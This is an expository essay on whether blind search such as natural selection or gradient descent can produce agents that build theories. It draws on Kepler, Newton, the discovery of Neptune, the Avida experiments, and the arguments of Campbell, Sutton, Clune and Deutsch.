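# Can theory-free search, such as evolution or machine learning, produce agents that build theories?

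## What is being asked, and what counts as a theory

Theory-free search tries variants of something and keeps those that score better, without an explicit theory of the problem or of how the product works. Natural selection is the oldest example. Machine learning is a much newer one, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program does well on a set of examples. Some philosophers deny that machine learning qualifies. A theory is an explicit account of what produces the observations, which its holder can revise and use to predict what would happen in cases nobody has yet seen. Whether theory-free search can produce agents that build theories is a question for the philosophy of science as much as for biology or artificial intelligence (AI).

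Natural selection has no foresight. It cannot favour a mutation for its usefulness a thousand generations later, and it contains no description of light, weather or planets. Yet it produced people such as the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who in 1846 calculated where an unseen planet had to be. Perhaps a similar process running on computers could also produce agents with foresight, but the human case may be a poor guide, because the search took so long and may have been so lucky.

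### Three meanings of "theory-free"

People apply "theory-free" to the designer, the search and the product, and these are different claims. A designer may have no theory of intelligence. An engineer, for example, can know how to train a large network without knowing what reasoning consists of. A search may have no theory of the problem, as when the same training procedure works for both chess positions and protein shapes. A product may contain no theory, like a spam filter that counts suspicious words but represents nothing about why people send spam.

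Natural selection had no designer and no theory of anything, yet some of its products hold theories. Conversely, people use an excellent theory of the tides to compute a printed tide table, but the table itself contains only numbers. So nobody can infer whether a product holds a theory from whether its maker had one. The puzzle concerns the case where nobody has a theory of intelligence and the search has no theory of the problem, but the product builds theories.

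In many disputes, people move from one of these claims to another. In 2008 Chris Anderson argued in the magazine *Wired* that the amount of data now available had made the scientific method obsolete. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) calls such early claims seriously flawed hype. Anderson's conclusion doesn't follow, because a science can still need hypotheses about its subject even if one of its methods needs none. Termine and colleagues use "theory" for the knowledge of a scientific field, such as physics or biology, so their question is about the search. They discuss the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, who held in 2015 that machine learning depends on theory from outside, because somebody has to choose which quantities are relevant, but is free of it inside, because the method assumes nothing about how those quantities depend on one another. Even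 if Pietsch is right, the person choosing the quantities may have no theory of intelligence, and the trained model may have no theory of planets.

### How selection and gradient descent work

The psychologist Donald Campbell called the general pattern of natural selection "blind variation and selective retention". A process produces variants and keeps the ones that succeed. The variation is blind in the sense that a variant's usefulness does not affect its chance of appearing, though some variants may be more likely than others. In biology, organisms in a population differ, and offspring inherit some of the differences. Some organisms leave more offspring than others, partly because of what they inherited, so their traits become more common. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply new differences, and the cycle repeats.

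Most current machine learning uses gradient descent instead. The system being trained, often a neural network, has a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, here called W. A loss function L measures how badly the system does on the training data. A common choice, which Termine and colleagues use as their example, is the mean squared error: take the difference between each correct answer and the system's answer, square it, and average the squares. The procedure then computes the gradient of L, which is the slope of the error with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter a little way downhill:

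W ← W − η∇L(W)

Here ∇L is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the step size. In the usual "stochastic" version, the computer saves time by estimating the gradient from a small sample of the data at each step.

A toy case shows the difference between gradient descent and selection. A system with a single parameter w predicts y = wx, and its only example is x = 2, y = 6, so the right value is w = 3. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the error is 4 and the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss there is 2(wx − y)x = −16, so a gradient descent step with η = 0.05 takes w to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76. Selection might instead produce two random variants, say w = 0.7 and w = 1.4, score them at 21.16 and 10.24, discard the worse and breed from the better.

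Selection and gradient descent differ little in efficiency with one parameter, but enormously with a billion. Testing a random variant yields only a single score, and most random changes to a working system do harm. The gradient gives a direction for each of the billion parameters at once, and calculating it takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. However, gradient descent requires a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters. Selection can work on anything that can succeed or fail, including animals whose success nobody could write down as a formula.

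Gradient descent is not blind in Campbell's sense, because it computes the direction of each step before taking it. But it need not contain a theory of the problem. The slope measures how the error changes when a parameter changes, and doesn't explain why planets or proteins behave as they do. Gradient descent and evolution both respond to what improves the score now, so either can get stuck where every small change makes the score worse, even though a far better solution exists elsewhere.

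The rest of this report distinguishes the outer search, the slow process that shapes a learner, from the inner learner it produces. In evolution, natural selection is the outer search and the brain is the inner learner. Selection shaped brains over many generations, but no gene encodes the position of Neptune, which people discovered using astronomy they had learned within their own lifetimes. In machine learning, training is the outer search and the trained network is the inner learner, if it can learn at all.

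### What a theory adds to a predictor

A predictor is a system that gives accurate outputs for inputs like those in its training data, whether or not it represents what produces the data. We can learn little about the causes from good predictions alone. In Johannes Kepler's time, astronomers had three incompatible models of the planets, by Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho Brahe. *From Kepler to Newton* (2021) recounts that all three predicted well in the near term and failed over longer periods.

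Kepler's own first law, published in 1609, was that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He got there partly by trial and error. Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, note that he fitted many ovoids to the observations, and needed four years to settle on an ellipse for Mars. *Where do statistical models come from?* recasts the result as a line fitted to Kepler's 28 data points for Mars. If r is the distance of Mars from the Sun and θ the angle that gives its place on the orbit, then

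1/r = 0.662062 + 0.061333 cos θ

and the fit is almost perfect (R² = .999, where 1 would mean that the line accounts for all the variation). The two numbers fix the whole ellipse. Their ratio gives an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of about 0.093, and the average of the planet's nearest and farthest distances comes out at 1.52 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Put in an angle and out comes a distance. As a predictor for Mars it is superb, but nothing in it refers to a force, and for Venus one has to start again with new data.

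Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, from 1687, says that two bodies of masses M and m at a distance r attract each other with a force F = GMm/r², where G is a constant. Combined with his laws of motion it yields Kepler's laws. The simplest case is a circular orbit. A planet that takes a time T to go round a circle of radius r needs an inward force of 4π²mr/T² to stay on it. Set that equal to the gravitational force, cancel m, and the result is

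T² = (4π²/GM) r³

This is Kepler's third law: the square of the period grows as the cube of the distance. According to *Distinguishing Standard from Modified Gravity in the Local Group and beyond* (2018), Kepler had noticed that Jupiter's moons obey the same law with a different constant. Kepler could only record this difference, but Newton's version explains it. The constant in the equation above depends on M, the mass of the central body, and Jupiter's mass is different from the Sun's.

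The same equation can also be used to answer "what if" questions. *How Quantum Theory Helps us Explain* (2011) points out that Kepler's laws would have failed if gravity had followed an inverse-cube law. If r³ replaces r² in the force, the derivation gives T² growing as the fourth power of the distance. A fitted curve has no force term to change, and no term for an action such as firing a rocket engine or adding a heavy body to the system. Camps-Valls and colleagues tie understanding to these two abilities, predicting the results of interventions and working out what would have happened otherwise. As a warning, they cite the Oracle of Delphi, whose accurate predictions often led to disaster because the people who received them did not understand them.

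And the law reached cases outside the data behind it. Edmond Halley used it to calculate a comet's long ellipse from the part of the path that observers had seen, and he predicted its return. Albert Einstein, whom *Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011) quotes, located the difference in the form of the laws. Kepler's describe the finished orbit, whereas Newton's is a differential law, which takes the state of things at one moment and gives the change at the next. One can start it from any arrangement of bodies, including arrangements that have never existed. (The contrast is between two formulas. Kepler the man had plenty of ideas about forces and mixed them into the same book.)

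Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, declines to say whether this is a difference in kind. He treats both explanations and predictive models as functions from observations to predictions, and asks only how far beyond the data each continues to work. This makes the matter conveniently measurable, but I think it leaves out revision, and it can hide what a system has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a network predicted planetary paths accurately, but when researchers had it produce forces, those forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

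### Why revision is hard: Neptune and Vulcan

Newton's law also implies that Kepler's ellipses are only approximately right, because the planets pull on one another. Astronomers could calculate these disturbances, but their predictions for Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781, repeatedly failed to match its observed positions.

*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reviews the explanations proposed for why Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled the tables of its motion, blamed the old observations, made when people still took Uranus for a star. But the modern observations then strayed from his tables as well. Others suggested that a comet had struck the planet, that it was moving through a resisting medium, or that it had a massive moon, but none of these ideas fitted the observations. The remaining possibilities were that gravity followed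 a different law so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

Le Verrier never doubted Newton's theory of gravity. He calculated where the extra planet should be and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, who received the letter on 23 September 1846. That night Galle and a younger colleague, Heinrich d'Arrest, found Neptune, an object missing from their star chart, about one degree from the predicted place. Le Verrier had predicted the planet's direction well, but his estimates of its mass and orbit were much less accurate. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) puts his mass estimate at 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is about 17, and his orbit was a fifth too wide.

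Mercury looked like the same problem. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 527 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) reports that Le Verrier found 38 more in 1859 that he could not account for, and that Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43 in 1882. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. This was a reasonable guess. Batygin and colleagues calculate that a planet of about three Earth masses, circling the Sun every three days, would have produced the effect, and such planets are common around other stars. An amateur astronomer reported seeing Vulcan cross the Sun. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) notes that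 Le Verrier conceded the object was too light to explain the extra movement but still believed in Vulcan.

But Vulcan did not exist. Some astronomers tried altering the law of gravity instead, and that failed too. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaces Newton's force with the curvature of space and time, accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described the logical difficulty before Einstein's answer came. Let N be Newton's laws and A be everything else that goes into a prediction, including the list of planets, their masses, and the accuracy of the telescopes. N and A together imply an observation O. If O fails to appear, something in N or A is false, but logic alone doesn't show which part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses Uranus and Mercury as its classic example, since the same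 repair succeeded in one case and failed in the other.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, turned this into an account of how scientists work. They protect a "hard core", such as Newton's laws, by adjusting a "protective belt" of other assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Karl Popper had wanted scientists to give up refuted theories, but Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's despite Mercury's orbit. His test was whether successive adjustments keep predicting new facts that turn out to be true. The proposal that Neptune existed passed this test, but the proposal that Vulcan existed did not. However, the test gives a result only late, and it doesn't supply a replacement theory. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, stressed that replacing a theory takes a long time because scientists have to change the framework in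 which they describe the problem.

A score has the limitation that Duhem described, in that it measures the failure of the whole without identifying which assumption is at fault. Gradient descent works around this by adjusting every parameter according to how changing it affects the error, which reduces error well but may be a poor way to find a new theory. An astronomer could have added 43 arcseconds per century to the tables for Mercury and predicted its position very well, but that patch would not have predicted how far starlight bends near the Sun. General relativity predicted both, and observations of the bending at the 1919 eclipse agreed reasonably well. This does not rule out reaching theories through search by score, because natural selection used only scores and still produced an inner learner, Einstein, who revised the theory of gravity.

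### Possible, affordable, or already done?

This question contains at least three others. Can theory-free search in principle produce a theory-builder, an agent that forms theories, tests them and replaces them when they fail? Is it practical, given the computation, data and luck it might take? Has it already happened in a machine?

These three questions call for different evidence. A single clear case is enough to show that theory-free search can produce agents that build theories, however wasteful the search was, and human beings are the obvious candidate. How much computation a new search would need depends on how much of evolution's work it would have to repeat, and on how much faster gradient descent is than selection. Finding out whether it has already happened means examining particular systems. Accurate predictions aren't enough evidence, because Kepler's line for Mars gives those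 without being a theory. Better evidence would be a system that handles a case unlike its data, answers a "what if" question, or gives up an assumption it had relied on. Theory-free search might still be able to produce such a system even if no machine today can do these things. If one can, we would still need to check whether the search that produced it was free of theory.

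## The view that natural selection has already shown it can be done

Natural selection is a theory-free search, and it produced the brains of Newton and Einstein. People who hold this view take this as proof that such a search can produce agents that build theories, and they see the remaining problems as engineering.

### The existence argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that evolved intelligence should make people confident of building the artificial kind. His comparison was with flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the passage and summarise the reasoning, which comes to this:

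1. Natural selection produced intelligence, and did so several times under tight constraints.
2. Engineers already far outdo natural selection in some areas, and will probably overtake it in the others.
3. So engineers will probably produce intelligence too, and fairly soon.

The philosopher David Chalmers was more careful about what the first premise has to say. His argument, from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, runs roughly as follows:

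1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means and without a miracle.
2. If it did, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something stops people from making it.

"Before long" means within centuries, and the things that might stop people include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Chalmers added the words about mechanical means and miracles to deal with the objection that evolution had supernatural help, or an extraordinary amount of luck, which engineers couldn't count on. With the added words, anyone who makes this objection has to reject the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution worked without forethought, so people, who have some, should be able to get the same result much faster.

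Neither version mentions theories. The part that bears on theory-builders is more modest:

1. Natural selection is a theory-free search.
2. Natural selection produced people, and people build theories.
3. So a theory-free search can produce theory-builders.

This argument leaves open whether engineers could do the same, at what cost and how quickly, and it is much harder to reject. But two doubts about its second premise are worth answering. First, random changes seem a poor way to make anything as intricate as a brain. Second, even if natural selection made the brain, it may not be what produced the theories, since people had brains much like ours for many thousands of years before anyone had a theory of gravity.

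### Why cumulative selection is not chance

The biologist Richard Dawkins answered the doubt about random changes with a toy example in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The aim is to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, the number of possible strings is

27²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰

A program that types whole strings at random and keeps nothing from one try to the next will need about 10⁴⁰ tries on average. At a billion billion tries a second, that would take some 27,000 times the age of the universe.

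Now let the program keep its current string. On each try it picks one position at random, puts a random symbol there, and keeps the new string unless it matches the target in fewer places than the old one. If k characters are still wrong, an improvement requires the program to pick one of those positions (probability k/28) and then the right symbol for it (1/27). The chance is k/756, so the average wait is 756/k tries. The first correct character takes about 27 tries and the last takes 756. If every character is wrong at the start, the expected total is

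756 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ≈ 2,970

The changes are as random as before. Retention alone has brought the number of tries down from about 10⁴⁰ to about 3,000. (Dawkins's own program made many imperfect copies of the string in each generation and bred from the closest. It needed 43 generations on its first run.)

Dawkins warned that the example is misleading, because the program compares each string with a target fixed in advance. Nature has no such target. The program also gives half marks to a string with half its characters right, even though the string is still gibberish. If only the complete sentence scored, there would be no partial successes to keep, and the expected number of tries would return to roughly 10⁴⁰. The example therefore refutes the idea that blind variation can produce only what a single random draw could, but it doesn't show whether useful intermediate stages exist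 in any real case.

### Avida: selection without a target string

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, examined this with Avida, a software platform for "digital organisms", which are small programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for processing time. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 for copying itself and 35 that did nothing. Every population started as 3,600 identical copies of this ancestor and ran for the equivalent of almost 16,000 ancestral generations.

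A program could earn extra processing time, and so reproduce faster, by reading in strings of 32 binary digits and outputting the correct result of a logical operation on them. The researchers rewarded nine operations. The easiest doubled the rate at which a program gained processing time, and the hardest, called EQU for "equals", multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, a program must output a 1 at every position where two strings agree and a 0 at every position where they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions, "nand", does any logic. It gives 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands, coordinated with the instructions that move the digits around. The reward depended only on the output, not on how the program computed it.

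EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. Another 50 populations lived in an environment where EQU earned its usual reward but the simpler operations earned nothing. None of them evolved EQU, although they produced more variants on average, about 21 million against 12 million. Both figures are tiny fractions of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length. The researchers also removed the reward for one or two simpler operations at a time, in 36 combinations. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, so its evolution evidently depended on rewards for some simpler operations, but not on any particular one.

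The route was less direct than in the string example. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, EQU appeared on the 111th change in the line of descent. A single mutation produced it, but it depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, most of which had accumulated earlier. The previous mutation had destroyed a simpler operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation, EQU disappeared too. The string program above would have rejected the harmful mutation, because it never accepts a worse score.

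Lenski and colleagues chose a task, EQU, that can be built from simpler useful tasks. They acknowledge that this could look like rigging the experiment, but answer that evolutionary theory requires such an arrangement. Their control experiment supports them, since EQU never evolved when simpler tasks went unrewarded. This is a good answer for biology, but Avida's designers still had to choose the nine tasks and set a reward that doubled with each extra nand a task required, even though they didn't write the winning program. Our ancestors evidently had some series of useful steps that led to theory-building, perhaps through tool-making, imitation and language. An engineer who wants to repeat the result in a machine has to find or construct another such series.

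### Campbell's thesis: theories by trial and error

The second doubt was that natural selection might be responsible for brains but not for theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* distinguishes two programmes, one about the evolution of the brains and senses that make knowledge possible, the other about the evolution of ideas and scientific theories. Donald Campbell combined them in 1960 by claiming that blind variation and selective retention underlie every real gain in knowledge, from an animal's adaptations to a scientist's hypotheses.

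Campbell's reasoning was largely conceptual. Finding a solution that someone already knows adds nothing new, and the attempts that lead to a solution nobody knows must be, in his words, "going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience, and in this sense blind". He also described a hierarchy in which safer kinds of trial stand in for more dangerous ones. An animal can discover a cliff by walking over it, but an animal with eyes can explore by looking, and a person can try out a route in thought. In each case, one process generates trials and another rejects most of them.

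The obvious objection is that scientists don't guess blindly. Le Verrier, for example, calculated a position for Neptune from Newton's laws. Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, gives the example of August Kekulé, the chemist who worked out that the benzene molecule forms a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him both form the hypothesis and test it. Kronfeldner calls this "coupling", meaning that the factors that select an idea also influence which ideas appear. In biological evolution, by contrast, a mutation's usefulness has no effect on its chance of appearing.

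Campbell had two replies. One was that by "blind" he meant unjustified, meaning that nobody knows in advance whether a new idea will turn out to be any good. Le Verrier, for example, predicted Neptune and Vulcan by the same method, and only observation could show which of them existed. Kronfeldner accepts the point but thinks it trivialises the thesis, because "ideas can fail" is a far weaker claim than "ideas arise without direction" and explains much less. The weaker meaning also applies to nearly everything. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes and disputes Bruce Neilson's reading, according to which Campbell would call even a deterministic computer program blind if its rules of thumb might be wrong. By that standard gradient descent is blind as well, since the slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the descent will reach a good solution.

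The other reply was that the guidance came from earlier variation and selection. Kekulé's chemistry consisted of earlier guesses that had survived, and his brain was the product of a very long series of mutations and selection. Kronfeldner answers that a blind process lower in the hierarchy doesn't mean that scientists form hypotheses blindly. This seems right as a description of what scientists do, and even writers sympathetic to Campbell have retreated from his original wording. Heintz defends Campbell's wider project but criticises its reliance on blind variation and selective retention. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suspects that the argument has lasted half a century because neither side defined "blindness" or "creativity" properly. He proposes to describe each idea by how probable it was at the outset, how useful it proved, and how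 much its creator already knew about its usefulness.

The existence argument, however, depends only on the outer search, natural selection, having been blind. Scientists' own thinking need not be. If people are good at theories because their guesses are guided, then a blind process produced guided guessers, which is enough to support the argument. Campbell's stronger claim would matter if it gave engineers a method for building theories, but it hardly does, because knowing that a scientist generates and rejects ideas doesn't explain how she generates such good ones.

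### Programmes for building it

Some AI researchers have concluded that engineers should build only the search process and let it discover the rest. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), made the best-known case for this in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His evidence comes from the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what people knew about the subject, which helped for a while. But search and learning, two general methods that can use ever more computing power, later did better. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are far too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them. He wants systems that can make discoveries as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have already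 discovered.

This is a generalisation about performance, drawn from engineering experience. A program that wins at Go or transcribes speech may only predict, without building theories. The winning methods also relied partly on human design. Sutton acknowledges that designers still build a few general ideas into modern vision systems, such as treating a shape the same way wherever it appears in the image.

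Jeff Clune relies on evolution more directly. In *AI-GAs* (2019) he contrasts his proposal with the "manual AI approach", in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would instead learn how to produce general AI. Clune says that it needs three "pillars": a search for network architectures, a search for the learning algorithms themselves, and the automatic generation of environments in which to learn. He treats life on Earth as the proof that a simple algorithm can do this if it runs for long enough. He claims only that either approach might succeed first and that the field was neglecting this one. The third pillar addresses the difficulty that Avida exposed, where Lenski and colleagues supplied the nine graded tasks by hand. Clune wants the algorithm to keep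 inventing tasks that are just within a learner's reach.

David Silver and Sutton make a related proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think systems trained mainly on human writing will have difficulty going beyond what people already know. They propose that future agents learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods, with rewards from the world rather than from a human judge's opinion. Their example of this change is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error in a proof-checking program.

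Silver and Sutton also write that an agent trained to imitate human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get beyond either, they argue, an agent has to form hypotheses, run experiments and change its principles in response to the results. That is a fair description of a theory-builder, but it describes what they hope such training will produce. A proof checker is also an unusually helpful environment because it returns a definite result within moments, whereas Mercury's orbit puzzled astronomers for more than fifty years.

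### From "evolution did it" to "we can"

Moravec's comparison with flight supports the claim that intelligent machines are possible, but it gives theory-free search less support than it seems to. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but people achieved it partly by understanding it. The Wright brothers measured lift on model wings in a wind tunnel and used the results to design their aeroplane. Someone who thinks that building an intelligent machine requires a theory of intelligence could cite the same history.

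Shulman and Bostrom find a similar gap in the reasoning. They distinguish two arguments that are easy to confuse. The "argument from problem difficulty" is that blind evolution produced intelligence, so the problem can't be terribly hard, so clever engineers will solve it by some method. The last step depends on optimism about engineers, and evolution provides no evidence for that. If we are optimistic enough to think engineers could solve even the problems that defeat blind search, the appeal to evolution is unnecessary.

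The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" is that people will be able to rerun evolution's search on fast computers. This is closer to theory-free search, and the fact that evolution produced intelligence is stronger evidence here. Engineers could also avoid a lot of waste. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of the selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. But the argument works only if the computation is feasible and if evolution's success on Earth wasn't a fluke. The second condition is hard to check, because nobody could be around to observe a failure.

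AI development may also differ too much from natural selection for the success of one to be good evidence about the other. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems can meet these conditions, but so can many processes that have little else in common with the evolution of animals. The paper follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating being Darwinian as a matter of degree, and places AI some way from the clearest cases. Engineers choose changes because they expect them to work, can replace a whole design at once instead of modifying it slightly, and copy good ideas from rival systems, which mixes lines of descent.

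Boudry and Friederich argue against the claim that competition will make AI systems selfish, and they don't deny that people could build very intelligent machines. But their point also affects the existence argument. Chalmers expects people to succeed faster than evolution did, partly because people have foresight. But the more the engineers' understanding contributes, the less their success would prove about search without theory. If they leave their understanding out, the process is more like evolution, but it also needs more of the time and trial and error that evolution needed.

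Current machine learning falls somewhere between these. People choose the architecture, the data and the loss function with some foresight, which is what Boudry and Friederich have in mind, but the training itself can still be theory-free. Gradient descent also differs from natural selection, because it adjusts a single network and doesn't need a population, reproduction or inheritance. Evolution's success in producing humans who build theories therefore doesn't show that gradient descent will produce a theory-builder. Chalmers himself advised caution because every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, though he was writing in 2010, before large neural networks had their main successes.

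## The view that nobody can build a theorist without a theory of creativity

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks engineers won't produce a machine that builds theories by training programs to score well on tests. In his view, creating explanations takes a particular kind of program, and nobody yet knows what kind. He accepts that such a machine is possible and that evolution once produced creatures that build theories. He made the case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and the essay "Creative Blocks" (2012), starting from the philosophy of Karl Popper.

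### Guesses first, then criticism

Popper argued that people guess theories rather than derive them from observations. They then work out what follows from a theory and look for errors by argument or experiment, and a theory that survives is still a guess. David Hume had pointed out in the eighteenth century that no number of past sunrises logically implies another one, and Popper replied that science never needed that inference. In a passage quoted in Eliason's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch says that the main use of experience is to choose between theories people have already guessed.

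Deutsch's example is the calendar. He had seen dates that began with 19 on thousands of days, but he wasn't surprised when they began with 20, because he knew how calendars count. *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of an earlier book by Deutsch, argues that a formula can summarise the planets' positions without explaining them, as Kepler's line for Mars illustrated.

Deutsch also wants explanations to be hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A different god with a different grievance would explain winter just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be changed this freely, because it also implies that Australia has summer during the European winter.

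### Why more data would not help

The argument of "Creative Blocks", in the abridged version that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published, runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose computer can imitate any physical process, given enough time and memory. So some program could do whatever a brain does.
2. The ability that sets people apart is creating new explanations, and a program with this ability would differ in kind from all other programs.
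3. Nobody knows how the ability works.
4. Turning more experience, rewards and punishments into ideas or behaviour won't supply it, because people don't get explanations that way.
5. So a philosophical advance has to come first.

Deutsch supports the fourth step with the example of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. Suppose programmers want a program that outputs a new explanation of dark matter. If they list the acceptable answers in advance, they have already done the creative work. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don’t have AGI yet* quotes this passage. In the *Aeon Magazine* version of the essay, he compares building an AGI (artificial general intelligence, his term for a program with the full human ability) without understanding it to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough.

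But programmers can specify what an answer must achieve without listing the answers. A chess program's author specifies checkmate without knowing the moves that will lead there. Deutsch (2019) replies in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that the goal in chess is fixed, whereas a thinker can change the goal, play for an interesting position instead of a win, or invent another game. He therefore expects that engineers will have to give up defining a testable objective and training programs to meet it. Scientists do change their goals in this way. Einstein solved the problem of Mercury's orbit partly by abandoning the search for an unseen planet. But a search with a fixed objective can still produce agents that choose their own goals. Natural selection applied the same criterion throughout, reproductive success, and it produced people who choose other goals, including celibacy.

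### The missing judge

Engineers could imitate evolution directly, by letting programs vary and keeping the more intelligent ones. Deutsch rejected this too, in a sentence of "Creative Blocks" about the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Spelled out, his objection is this:

1. Selecting programs for general intelligence requires a test of general intelligence.
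2. The search has to test a huge number of programs, so the test must be automatic.
3. The Turing test is the natural candidate, but judging it well takes general intelligence.
4. So the automatic judge would already be the program the engineers were looking for.

Human judges might work instead. Talking for five minutes with each of 12 million programs, about as many as one of the rewarded Avida populations produced, would take a million hours. That is a year's work for 500 people, which is expensive but possible. The better objection, from Deutsch, is that the judges' verdicts would guide the search only if a program that keeps them unsure for longer is closer to being a person, and he sees no reason to expect that. The search needs partial successes to reward, as the *Hamlet* program did, but a chatbot may fool people for longer because it has better stock phrases.

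It therefore matters whether the ability to explain comes in degrees. Deutsch thinks that anyone who can create explanations at all can in principle explain anything that anyone else can. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel challenged this by asking whether the 21–24% of Americans who fall in the lowest level of a national literacy survey could have created the theory of quantum computing. If Patel is right that people differ in this ability, a search could increase it gradually.

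If Deutsch is right, the step from no ability to the full ability may still be short. He infers from the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees that engineers might be a single idea away from success. If so, blind variation starting from something apelike might also make the step, just as EQU appeared in one Avida population with a single mutation. A participant in the forum discussion points out that what humans gained may work only on top of what apes already have, which machines lacked. That would be a difficulty for both routes.

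The first premise is the weakest. People evolved general intelligence even though natural selection selected only for leaving descendants, so selection can produce an ability without testing for it directly. Engineers need some measure of general intelligence to aim a search at it, but a search aimed at something else might also produce it.

### Checking a theory of gravity automatically

Another participant in the discussion replies that explaining dark matter differs from passing the Turing test, because a computer can compare a proposed explanation with existing data without a thinking judge.

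Mercury's orbit is a good trial of this reply, because physicists know how the story ended. Imagine a search that scores each proposed law of gravity by how closely it matches the missing 43 arcseconds per century. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity falls off very slightly faster than the square of the distance, as 1/r^(2+δ). Under such a force a nearly circular orbit turns by πδ radians on each revolution. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions a century, so δ = 0.00000016 gives

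415 × π × 0.00000016 ≈ 0.000209 radians ≈ 43 arcseconds

Hall's law fits the drift in Mercury's orbit, but it is wrong. It also predicts that the Moon's orbit turns by about an extra 140 arcseconds per century, which Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's motion soon ruled out. A program with no understanding of gravity could have made both comparisons, so Deutsch's objection doesn't show that a computer can't reject a bad theory.

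Guiding a search towards a good theory is harder. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated what an unfinished version of Einstein's theory implied for Mercury and got only 18 arcseconds. A search that kept whichever law did better on Mercury would have discarded Einstein's draft and generated variants of Hall's law. Scoring proposals on many phenomena at once, and preferring simple laws, would reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them, because a theory can have the right basic idea while most of its predictions are still wrong.

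Selecting theorists also differs from selecting theories, because a program might find one right explanation by luck. Engineers would need to test it on many unrelated puzzles whose answers they had kept from it. The history of science supplies some, and people can construct artificial ones. Software could then score the program on how well its theories predict new cases, and this scoring requires much less than general intelligence.

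### Creativity as a by-product of copying

Deutsch's account of human evolution also makes a judge of intelligence seem less necessary. He argues in the 2019 essay that long before modern humans, our ancestors made clothes and campfires using knowledge that wasn't in their genes. A child who watches an adult gather kindling can't learn much by repeating the movements, because the next kindling will be somewhere else. She has to guess what each action is for and correct the guess when it fails. Even copying a complex culture therefore requires conjecture and criticism.

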